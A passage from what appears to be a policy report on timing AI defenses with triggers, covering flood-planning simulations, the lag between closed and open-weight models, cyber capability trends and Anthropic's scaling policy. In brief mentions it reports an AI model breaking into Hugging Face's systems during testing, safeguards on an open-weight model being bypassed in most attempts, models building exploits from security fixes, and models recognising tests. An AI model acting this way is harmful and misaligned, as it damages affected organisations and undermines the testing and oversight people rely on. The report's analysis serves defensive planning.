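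Competition can also lead developers to relax safeguards when the risk has not fallen. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without those safeguards. A public authority should respond to that situation by strengthening its defenses, because attackers can more easily gain access to a dangerous capability when its safeguards are weaker.

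Evidence that a risk has fallen can be harder to get than evidence that it has grown, as Raso and colleagues found when they tested triggers for a Dutch dam.

### Testing triggers by simulation

Planners can test a trigger before relying on it by simulating many possible futures and counting how often it fires too early, too late or not at all. Raso and colleagues did this in a 2019 study of the Afsluitdijk, a 32-kilometer dam that separates the Wadden Sea from the IJsselmeer. They considered a decision around 2050. If the yearly chance of the dam failing had risen above 1 in 5,000, the authorities would raise the dam. If the chance had dropped below 1 in 12,000, they could remove part of the dam's core and add natural features.

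The researchers did not know how fast the sea would rise or whether storm surges would become stronger, so they simulated the dam under a wide range of assumptions about both. For each possible trigger value, they calculated the chance of a false alarm under current conditions and of a missed alarm at the tipping point.

Their first signpost was the rate of sea-level rise, averaged over ten years. It detected a faster rise very well but was almost useless if the danger came from stronger storms. The second was the highest water level of each year, averaged over 20 years. It responded to both dangers, and some trigger values kept both kinds of error low. The combined cost of errors was lowest with a trigger between 2.3 and 2.6 meters, depending on which danger was growing.

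In the other direction, no trigger value for the same signpost could reliably show that the dam had become safer than necessary. One likely reason is that the difference between a failure chance of 1 in 12,000 and the dam's required standard of 1 in 10,000 is small compared with the natural variation between years. Adding data from four neighboring gauges greatly improved detection, but a significant risk of error remained. The calculation may overstate this improvement because it ignored correlation between the gauges, even though one storm can raise the water at all of them.

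Raso and colleagues chose the trigger value that minimizes the sum of the expected cost of a false alarm under current conditions and the expected cost of a missed alarm at the tipping point. This gives the two situations equal weight, which is reasonable when nobody can agree on the odds. Planners who think the threat is unlikely should give more weight to false alarms and set a higher trigger.

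Simulations can also help planners find signposts and put measures in order. *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker, 2016) applied both methods to the Waas, an invented river based on part of the Dutch Rhine. In robust decision-making, analysts test a plan in many futures, find where it fails, and revise it. Kwakkel and colleagues tested 14 policies in 5,000 futures each. With no policy, flood damage exceeded €50 billion in 972 of the 5,000 futures, and severe climate change combined with urban growth accounted for 91 percent of these.

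This suggested a trigger that would give early warning of severe climate change. Earlier work on the Rhine had found that one of the best signposts was the number of days with very *low* river flow, averaged over 30 years. The final plan builds dikes for a 1-in-500-year flood and raises them to a 1-in-1,000-year standard if low flows become common enough. This plan reduced costs, damage and deaths compared with the earlier versions.

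For the pathways method, the researchers used an algorithm to search for good sequences of measures. It evaluated 1,000 candidate pathways in 200 futures each and found 11 that offered different balances of cost, damage and deaths. The pathways' triggers were reactive, starting the next measure if a flood of a chosen size had occurred in the previous five years. None of the 11 was better on every criterion than the plan with the low-flow trigger.

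The comparison doesn't show which kind of trigger is better, because the plans also used different measures. Its main lesson for AI defense is that looking for the conditions in which a plan fails can uncover an early signpost, whereas the algorithm could choose only among the triggers it was given. The methods can also be combined, as in *Designing Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways using Many-Objective Robust Decision Making* (Kwakkel and Haasnoot, 2017), which used a version of robust decision-making to design pathways for the IJsselmeer.

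The closest equivalent for AI is a theoretical model of testing. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, place danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5, and let AI systems advance by one point per time step. Tests can miss a danger but never give false positives. With strong testing, evaluators notice that a system has crossed the threshold after half a step on average. Testing that is a quarter as sensitive takes 1.5 steps and has almost a 10 percent chance of missing the crossing.

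Results are much worse when evaluators have few tests for dangers beyond level 6. Strong testing still misses only about 10 percent of crossings, but weak testing misses 40 percent. If the threshold itself is in the poorly tested range, even evaluators with strong tests elsewhere miss more than 80 percent. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting the testing budget between dangers close to the current level and more severe ones. Evaluators who test only near the current level may miss a sudden rise, and those who test only around a distant threshold won't see models approaching it.

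These lags are part of the monitoring delay, M. If one step were one doubling, or 3.6 months, weak testing would take 5.4 months to detect the crossing, which is almost the whole buffer in the worked examples. Even the two-week patch campaign would be late if the authority waited for T. Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration and found it difficult to work out how sensitive real tests are. Until someone measures that sensitivity, a cautious authority should assume a longer monitoring delay than its evaluators promise and set its triggers lower to match.

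## Whether AI threats give enough warning

A trigger helps only if the new defense can be ready before the attack. The main argument that defenders can have enough time comes from Toner's 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The best models get more expensive to train each year, but once one has reached a given level of skill, other developers can soon match it for much less. A government could keep a dangerous skill away from terrorists for a while, but to do so indefinitely it would have to monitor ever more people and computers, with less and less success. Toner would rather use the time before the skill spreads, called the adaptation buffer, to build defenses against it.

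Waiting for warning signs before adopting threat-specific measures works only if four things are true. Defenders must be able to tell from leading models what attackers will soon be able to do. Those capabilities must spread slowly enough to leave time to respond. It must be possible to build defenses in that time, and people must start building them.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open-weight releases, and researchers can get better at forecasting particular dangerous skills, so that preparation starts before any model has them. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for one biological threat, novices creating known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help with it.

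### How long a skill takes to spread

Most estimates of the buffer compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. Analysts find the first closed model to score as well as a new open-weight model and count the months between the two releases.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short, self-contained tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on company networks, it got about as far as a model from almost seven months earlier.

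Other groups have made similar estimates. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested GLM-5.2. Lyptus Research made an estimate for cyber skills, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The research organization Epoch AI has published several estimates, which it lists in *Open-weight models*. For Epoch AI, Edwards and Emberson (2026) measured general ability in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, and Lee and Barry (2026) measured cyber skills in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*.

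| Source | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber, open-weight models of January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Cyber, two open-weight models of 2026 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| The Decoder | Cyber, estimate by Lyptus Research | 5.7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Cyber, GLM-5.3 (October 2026) | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
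| Epoch AI | General ability (October 2025) | About 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |

The figures differ partly because they come from different tests. An open-weight model may score nearly as well as a closed one on security knowledge but get less far in a long attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports large gaps between the leading American models and Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. In a second test, on 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the leading models managed to run their own code on the target for an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none.

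But Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack once in ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so the average can make a model look safer than it is. However, the simulated network had no defenders to notice failed attempts. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports another first success. Kimi K3 solved a task from a set of multi-stage attacks on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models had begun to solve such tasks only in early 2026.

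The result also depends on what analysts measure. Lee and Barry put GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, level with closed models from six or seven months earlier on overall cyber score. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) looked at a single skill in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, building a complete and sophisticated software attack without human help. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to have that skill, in April 2026, and GLM-5.3 followed four to five months later. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a reason to stress the danger. CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber skills, though that is a weaker claim than the one Fasano and colleagues make.

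The gap is shortest on the day a strong open-weight model comes out, and it grows until the next one. Epoch AI's figures suggest that cyber skills spread more slowly than general ability, but CAISI's suggest the opposite. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields.

A planner who assumes a buffer of 5.5 months is using the middle of AISI's latest range. Assuming four months would be more cautious. A patch campaign that takes three and a half months, including monitoring and deciding, would then have only two weeks to spare.

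Once an open-weight model is out, little else slows attackers down. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for similar closed models. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their attempts. Attackers who want to run a model on their own computer may have to wait longer, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the leading ones within a year.

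### How fast leading models improve

The buffer is less useful if models become much more dangerous while it lasts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, for METR, 2026) estimates that the length of the mostly software tasks that models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's original data showed a doubling time of around seven months between 2019 and 2025 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, METR, 2026). At the new pace, this length almost triples in 5.5 months, so by the time defenders have prepared for one level of skill, leading models are well beyond it.

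Estimates for cyber skills have changed just as quickly. In November 2025, AISI put the doubling time at eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Suppose a measure has a lead time of 12 months, monitoring and deciding take another three, and there is a buffer of 5.5 months. The planner should then start 9.5 months before leading models reach the dangerous level. That means starting when they are a little under half of the way to that level on the November estimate, but at a quarter of it on the February estimate.

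Two models released soon afterward, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat even the faster trend. AISI could not tell by how much, because it had only six tasks in its longest group and the models succeeded at almost all of them. It was also unclear whether the two models were an exception or the start of an even faster trend.

These measurements depend heavily on how much computing the testers allow. In the study that The Decoder describes, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete 3.1-hour tasks with the standard amount of computing and 10.5-hour tasks with five times as much. At the doubling time Lyptus Research estimated, 5.7 months, that difference equals about ten months of progress. An attacker who can pay for more computing may therefore already have skills that a standard test would not detect until next year's models.

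The doubling time seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data, accounting for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The task lengths were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a planner set a trigger on this scale, such an error would shift the starting date by more than four months, about as long as the buffer.

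*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the more basic objection that benchmarks overstate the length of tasks AI can handle in real work. At 80 percent reliability, Naam found the benchmark estimates too long by a factor of 33 for work at OpenAI and 41 for work at Google. If an attack on a real network is as messy as real research, attackers will need much better models than the benchmarks suggest, and defenders will have more time. But many attackers don't need 80 percent reliability, because a criminal who targets a thousand companies can make a living from a few successes.

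The pace probably also varies between threats. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent acceleration is mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models on huge numbers of problems. Cyber skills probably belong in the same group, since a computer can check whether an attack on a program worked. Progress in biology may be slower because an experiment can take weeks to check.

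Progress could also speed up further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's October assessment of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the increase probably came from AI's contribution to AI research.

### What forecasters got wrong

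Planners could start slow-to-implement measures early enough if forecasts of AI progress were reliable. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found most of them too cautious. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

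Some of the errors were large. Most forecasters expected models to complete three-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, and models did so in April. Todd expected faster progress than most and predicted a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

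Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he forecast about halfway between the old and new trends in case the faster pace didn't last. He also misread test scores. When progress is exponential, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20 percent, so a low score can leave much less warning time than it seems to.

Correcting for this by simply assuming the fastest progress anyone predicts would be a mistake. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best models would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already looked much too conservative. But in November Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours, close to the original forecast. METR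 had moved to harder tasks by then, so the comparison is rough.

Forecasters have also predicted the effects of AI more accurately than its abilities. Most expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd finds they were right. In the trial with novice biologists, experts overestimated how much AI would help. A planner should therefore expect test scores to rise sooner than most forecasters predict, without assuming attacks will increase as quickly.

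### How the warning can disappear

AI models have already made sudden jumps in ability, which can take them straight past an early trigger. AISI says Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill it has seen. An update to an existing model can also bring such a jump. AISI later tested an updated version of Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before.

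If the jump occurs in an open-weight model, there is no buffer unless the developer delays publishing the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai waited only two weeks before publishing the parameters of GLM-5.3. Two weeks is too short for almost any measure an authority hasn't already prepared.

Companies can also have stronger models unknown to outsiders. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Keeping a model internal may help defenders by slowing the spread of its capabilities, but it also hides what they should prepare for.

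Outside inspection can restore some of this warning. Anthropic said its redactions in METR's assessment protected information that could help competitors, but defenders mostly need to know what a model can do, which is less sensitive than how the company trained it. A legal duty to report dangerous capabilities to the government would help more than voluntary access. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that without such a duty, executives who find a dangerous biological capability may hesitate to tell officials for fear of a crackdown.

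A thief who copies a model's parameters gets its skills immediately, perhaps before the model's release, and the theft may go unnoticed for months. But the skills may reach one attacker instead of everyone, because a thief, unlike a developer who publishes a model, has reasons to keep the copy private. The largest models also need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer. Better security at AI companies is the obvious remedy. Toner is open to it as part of a broader strategy but argues against relying on secrecy forever.

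Toner also mentions a danger that is harder to guard against, a new technique that suddenly makes already released models better at hacking. Something close to this happened in August 2026. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from later training. GLM-5.2 had been public for two months, so anyone who knew the method and had enough computing power could in principle have made a similar improvement secretly. Testers can apply each new technique to older open-weight models to find out what attackers may soon do with them, but they can't take those models back. An authority that fears such techniques should plan to have no buffer.

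Finally, some states don't need to wait for a public model. A government with a strong AI industry may get access to unreleased models, and it can afford large computing budgets. Toner's argument is about terrorists and other attackers who depend on widely available models, so it mostly doesn't apply to these states. For them, the relevant gap is between the world's leading models and the best ones in their own country, and outsiders may not be able to measure it. But the most capable states could already carry out serious cyberattacks without AI, so defenses against them shouldn't depend on an AI trigger.

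### Warning and lead time for four threats

The same few months can be plenty for one threat and useless for another.

| Threat | Warning before attackers have the capability | Lead time of the main defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 4–7 months for a new level of skill, but sometimes none for a single flaw | Weeks for software makers, months or longer for hospitals |
| Biological attack | Nobody has measured it well | About a year for a limited screening program, longer for stockpiles and ventilation |
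| Fraud and impersonation | None, since the tools are already widespread | Days to months for new checks |
| Loss of control of AI systems | None that planners can count on | Unknown |

For software flaws, the warning in 2026 was long enough for companies that could patch their own code quickly. But that warning was about a general skill, which attackers can now get from an open-weight model. Defenders now have to worry about how much time they have for each flaw, and an attack can be ready before the fix reaches users. The code of the Firefox browser is public, so anyone can read a security fix before the finished update is delivered. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, report that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, and that victims had to click only once. Software makers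 can respond by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, but an organization that updates once a month is exposed for weeks even if it never misses an update.

In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI says that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026. But open-weight models mainly help defenders with skilled staff, which many hospitals lack.

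In biology, the warning may be longer than in computer security, because an attacker needs laboratory skills and materials as well as instructions, but the defenses also take much longer. The Next Web reports that SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on biology tasks and found that it was only a few months behind closed models and refused none of the tasks. This means written knowledge spreads about as fast in biology as in computer security. Nobody knows how much extra time the laboratory work gives defenders.

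Governments got some warning. The first signs that models might help novices appeared shortly before mid-2025. If the United States had started its 340-day DNA-screening program then, suppliers and researchers would have been following the full rules by mid-2026. Instead, the government issued the policy in November 2026. The tests were too ambiguous to show when a government had to act, so this warning was much easier to ignore than a working software attack.

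Fraud gives no warning of the kind Toner describes, because criminals can already write fluent messages and imitate voices with widely available tools. A trigger based on what leading models can do would come too late. But frauds are numerous and each usually does limited harm, so banks can learn from early losses in a way that biosecurity planners can't. A bank that sees more impersonation might require staff to call customers back on a known number before making large payments. This works only if the bank's count of impersonation cases is reasonably complete, and data on AI-assisted fraud are still poor.

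Toner explicitly leaves out loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes. The buffer argument assumes that a leading model is safe enough in its developer's hands and becomes dangerous when the wrong people get a similar one. If the leading model is itself the danger, there is no buffer. Toner adds that societies have long experience of adapting to tools that criminals can misuse, but none of living with machines more capable than people.

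A model can also cause harm before its public release, as the break-in at Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test showed. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think some of the most serious future risks may come from companies' internal use of models, which reviews before public release don't address. A trigger for this threat has to come during development. For example, a company could commit to stronger isolation before it lets a model work unsupervised on its own code. Even then, the test results might not be trustworthy, because models increasingly recognize tests.

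### Which measures can wait

If an authority needs three months to notice a new capability and decide what to do, AISI's range of four to seven months leaves it one to four months to put a measure in place. A cautious authority would plan for one month, so only measures that take less than that can wait until a leading model reaches the dangerous level. Examples are a patch campaign by software makers and disconnecting the most exposed systems from the internet. Even these are quick only if someone has already listed the systems and knows whom to call.

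Measures that take between a few months and about a year need an early trigger. Suppose a group of hospitals needs six months to build an emergency patch team. At METR's pace, the group should start when leading models reach two thirds of the dangerous level if the buffer is seven months, but before they reach 40 percent if the buffer is four months. Agreements on early access for defenders, tests for open-weight models and contracts for extra manufacturing capacity also fall into this category. The trigger for all these measures should be fairly low, because much of the work is cheap and jumps in capability are common.

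Some measures have to start now because they are slow. These include DNA-synthesis screening, mask stockpiles, better ventilation, disease surveillance and replacing hospital equipment that can't be patched. Work on vaccine factories also has to start before laboratories have identified a particular pathogen, though developing the vaccine for that pathogen can wait until then.

Other measures have to start now because the warning may never come. They include secure isolation and monitoring of models inside AI companies, protection of model parameters against theft, and a duty to tell the government about dangerous capabilities. Offline backups help against both ordinary criminals and a state attacker with a secret model. Faster routine updating is also overdue, since anyone can already download a model that turns published fixes into attacks.

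## Making sure a trigger leads to action

A measure can safely wait for a trigger only if someone will start it when the trigger fires. There may be nobody responsible for responding. The Dutch signal group, for instance, can warn of faster sea-level rise, but officials are free to ignore its warnings. Someone may be responsible but have no money, as with the new Thames barrier, which still had no source of funding in August 2026. Or they may lack the legal power, like the US officials who can impose DNA screening on federally funded researchers but need an act of Congress to cover everyone else.

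The people who monitor the signpost may also have a strong reason to deny that the trigger fired. A hospital manager who would have to pay for an emergency patch team may argue that last month's attacks were unusual. AI companies have the most experience with this problem in AI defense, because since 2023 they have written triggers that could force them to delay their own products.

### How if-then commitments are meant to work

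In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky explained that an if-then commitment requires a developer to delay releasing a model or developing it further if the model reaches the dangerous capability before the promised safeguards are ready.

The primer's main example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer could release such a model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting that advice. It would also have to store the model where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its parameters, which rules out an open-weight release. A developer that couldn't meet both conditions should not even keep the model.

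This last requirement means the developer has to stop early, because if it waited for proof that a model had the capability, it would already be storing the model. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a margin, so that the safeguards become due when tests show the capability is near. Flood planners set their triggers before the tipping point for the same reason.

The design appealed to people who disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous. People who expected a dangerous capability soon would get safeguards soon, and anyone who thought it would never arrive was agreeing to little more than regular testing. A commitment also gave developers a deadline. Anthropic, for example, said several of its teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of finishing the next set of safeguards before the models that would need them were ready.

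By mid-2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published policies of this kind, but they differed in how much they left to judgment. OpenAI scored each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, and would not release a model that still scored above medium with its safeguards in place. Google DeepMind defined dangerous capability levels but decided case by case which safeguards to apply at each level.

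### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 2 covered the models of the time, and Level 3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic left Level 4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. Anthropic committed to pausing if a model reached a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready.

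The company hoped the policy would make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that competitors would copy it. It expected some later safeguards to be too difficult for one company alone, but thought by then the world would see the danger and governments would help.

Some of this worked. Anthropic activated its Level 3 safeguards in May 2025, 20 months after publishing the policy. These included classifiers, filters that check users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop these filters. Eleven other companies adopted similar policies, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organization GovAI.

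A trigger led to action in 2025, even though Anthropic wasn't sure that its model had crossed the threshold. But this was a fairly easy case. Anthropic had spent months preparing the safeguards, it controlled everything it needed to install them, and it describes the cost as reasonable.

Anthropic's own records also show how much freedom it had in applying and changing its policy. In October 2024, it disclosed several small departures from the policy. One round of tests finished three days late. In one field, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required, because nobody knew how to predict such margins with confidence. In May 2025, the month it activated Level 3, Anthropic also narrowed the Level 3 security standard by excluding theft by sophisticated insiders. It called this a minor revision, and it may have been, but Anthropic was rewriting a standard that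 it had to meet itself.

### What version 3.0 changed

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause and divided the safeguards into two lists. One contains what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, including keeping its Level 3 protections. The other contains what it thinks the whole industry should do, such as protecting models against theft by hostile states. Anthropic had previously committed to some of these costlier measures itself, but now says it can't promise to take them alone.

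| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready in time | Pause development and release | No commitment to pause |
| Existing Level 3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
| Protection against theft by states | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| If competitors have weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic starts from a lower level and does more if others do or if it has a clear lead |
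| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Adds an overall risk report every three to six months and a list of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic's main reason was competition. If it paused and others did not, less careful developers might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company also found its thresholds more ambiguous, and the US government less willing to act, than it had expected. Some of the higher safeguards were more than any single company could achieve alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

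Any trigger, whoever sets it, can also discourage people from declaring that it has been met. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic thought its old policy had created perverse incentives. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could lead to very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it.

An example with invented figures shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose declaring a crossing costs a company $1 billion in delayed sales, and hiding one costs $2 billion in lost trust if anyone finds out. Hiding it is then cheaper if the chance of discovery is below 50 percent. Outside evaluators can raise that chance. A cheaper response also weakens the incentive to hide. If declaring cost only $200 million, hiding would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery were below 10 percent.

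An episode shortly before the rewrite shows why outsiders find such decisions hard to judge. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgment than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped that obligation. Anthropic wasn't avoiding the work, because it had already promised a sabotage risk report for each new model of this class, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Still, nobody outside the company could tell whether the consequences of declaring a crossing had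 influenced its judgment.

### The case against the change

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to Anthropic dropping its pause commitment. They think this makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A real pause would also have shown that the company took the danger seriously. They expect a much weaker reaction if Anthropic publishes a report admitting that the risk is too high and releases the model anyway.

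Anthropic also lost some trust by making the change. The old policy had always contained an escape clause, at first only for extreme emergencies and later for any case where a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But many people had understood the pause commitment as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them. Other companies had modeled their policies on Anthropic's and might now weaken their own without adding anything in return. The new reports depend largely on Anthropic's assessment of its own work.

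Williams and Freund nevertheless became more positive about the new version as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think the competition problem is real. In their view, Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last option because it is honest, and because the second would tempt the company to argue that any extra risk was small. They also value the risk reports, which cover some models the company uses only internally. But they say that if competition is the obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone.

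The argument from competition explains why Anthropic removed the pause, but not why it promised so little in its place. Williams and Freund suggest commitments that would have placed little burden on it, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing its most capable models.

### A threshold crossed in November 2026

The new policy's threshold for AI research requires that capabilities improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the work. AI must also plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the speedup. In August, Anthropic reported that its leading indicators suggested a speedup of less than twofold.

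Outside evaluators were less sure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in Anthropic's private report, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, relied on METR's public assessment of the company, from which Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence, and concluded that the threshold had been crossed by early November. No measurement of research speed is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the decision had to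 rest on judgment.

On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, because benchmark results show an acceleration only after the underlying research is done. Relying on forecasts has the advantage of making the trigger earlier, but outsiders can't check forecasts that the company keeps secret.

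The declaration appeared in an amendment to the prospectus for Anthropic's sale of shares. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A public agency waiting for this signal would have had to read securities filings to find it. The company may have declared the crossing partly because a business that sells shares can face legal penalties for hiding important risks from investors.

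The policy did not require Anthropic to stop. It called for work toward safety goals, such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behavior by staff or models. It also called for better internal methods of finding ways around the company's filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this last goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early and a month before the declaration.

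On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of six weeks or more in training the company's next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's parameters and improve its behavior, and would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. It was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Amodei called the decision proactive and said no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the six weeks as a delay to the model's release. It also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had recently held back new models because its misuse filters were not yet good enough for them.

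Anthropic therefore chose to do roughly what the old policy might have required. Supporters of version 3.0 can point out that the company paused without a binding promise, as it had said in April it was free to do. Critics can reply that it was also free to end the pause. Nolan reports that the company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, which weakens the argument that no company can afford to slow down. But the delay was short, and one morning's share price is weak evidence of what a long pause would cost.

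Even Anthropic does not regard voluntary restraint as enough. In June 2026, it warned that a slowdown by one company could backfire if less cautious developers carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of development. One limit would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports parts of the proposal but considers even the best current safety practices woefully inadequate.

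### What carries over to governments

Governments will probably find it easier to keep a promise to build defenses than a promise to halt AI development. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment mainly because of competition, which mostly doesn't affect public defenses. Governments don't compete for customers, and a country that stocks masks or repairs its hospitals' software does not fall behind its rivals. Competition matters more if a trigger would restrict AI development. Amodei opposes stopping development altogether partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

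Capability tests are as ambiguous for governments as they are for companies. Officials also have reasons to deny that a trigger has been met, though these differ from a company's. If they raise a false alarm, people will notice and know whom to blame, while the harm from a missed alarm may come years later, when someone else is in charge. The finance ministry may dispute the evidence because it would have to pay for the response. Ministers may fear that an announcement will cause panic or embarrass an AI industry they have been trying to attract.

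Governments have a remedy that a single company lacks, because they can divide the work among separate bodies. Anthropic wrote its thresholds, ran most of the tests, decided what the results meant and revised the policy. A government can have a scientific institute measure the signpost, a ministry run the response and the legislature approve changes to the trigger. The institute doesn't pay for the response, so it has less reason to distort the result. In the Thames plan, the Environment Agency both measures the signposts and revises the dates. However, the agency publishes its readings and doesn't lose sales when it reports bad news.

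### Money that moves on a forecast

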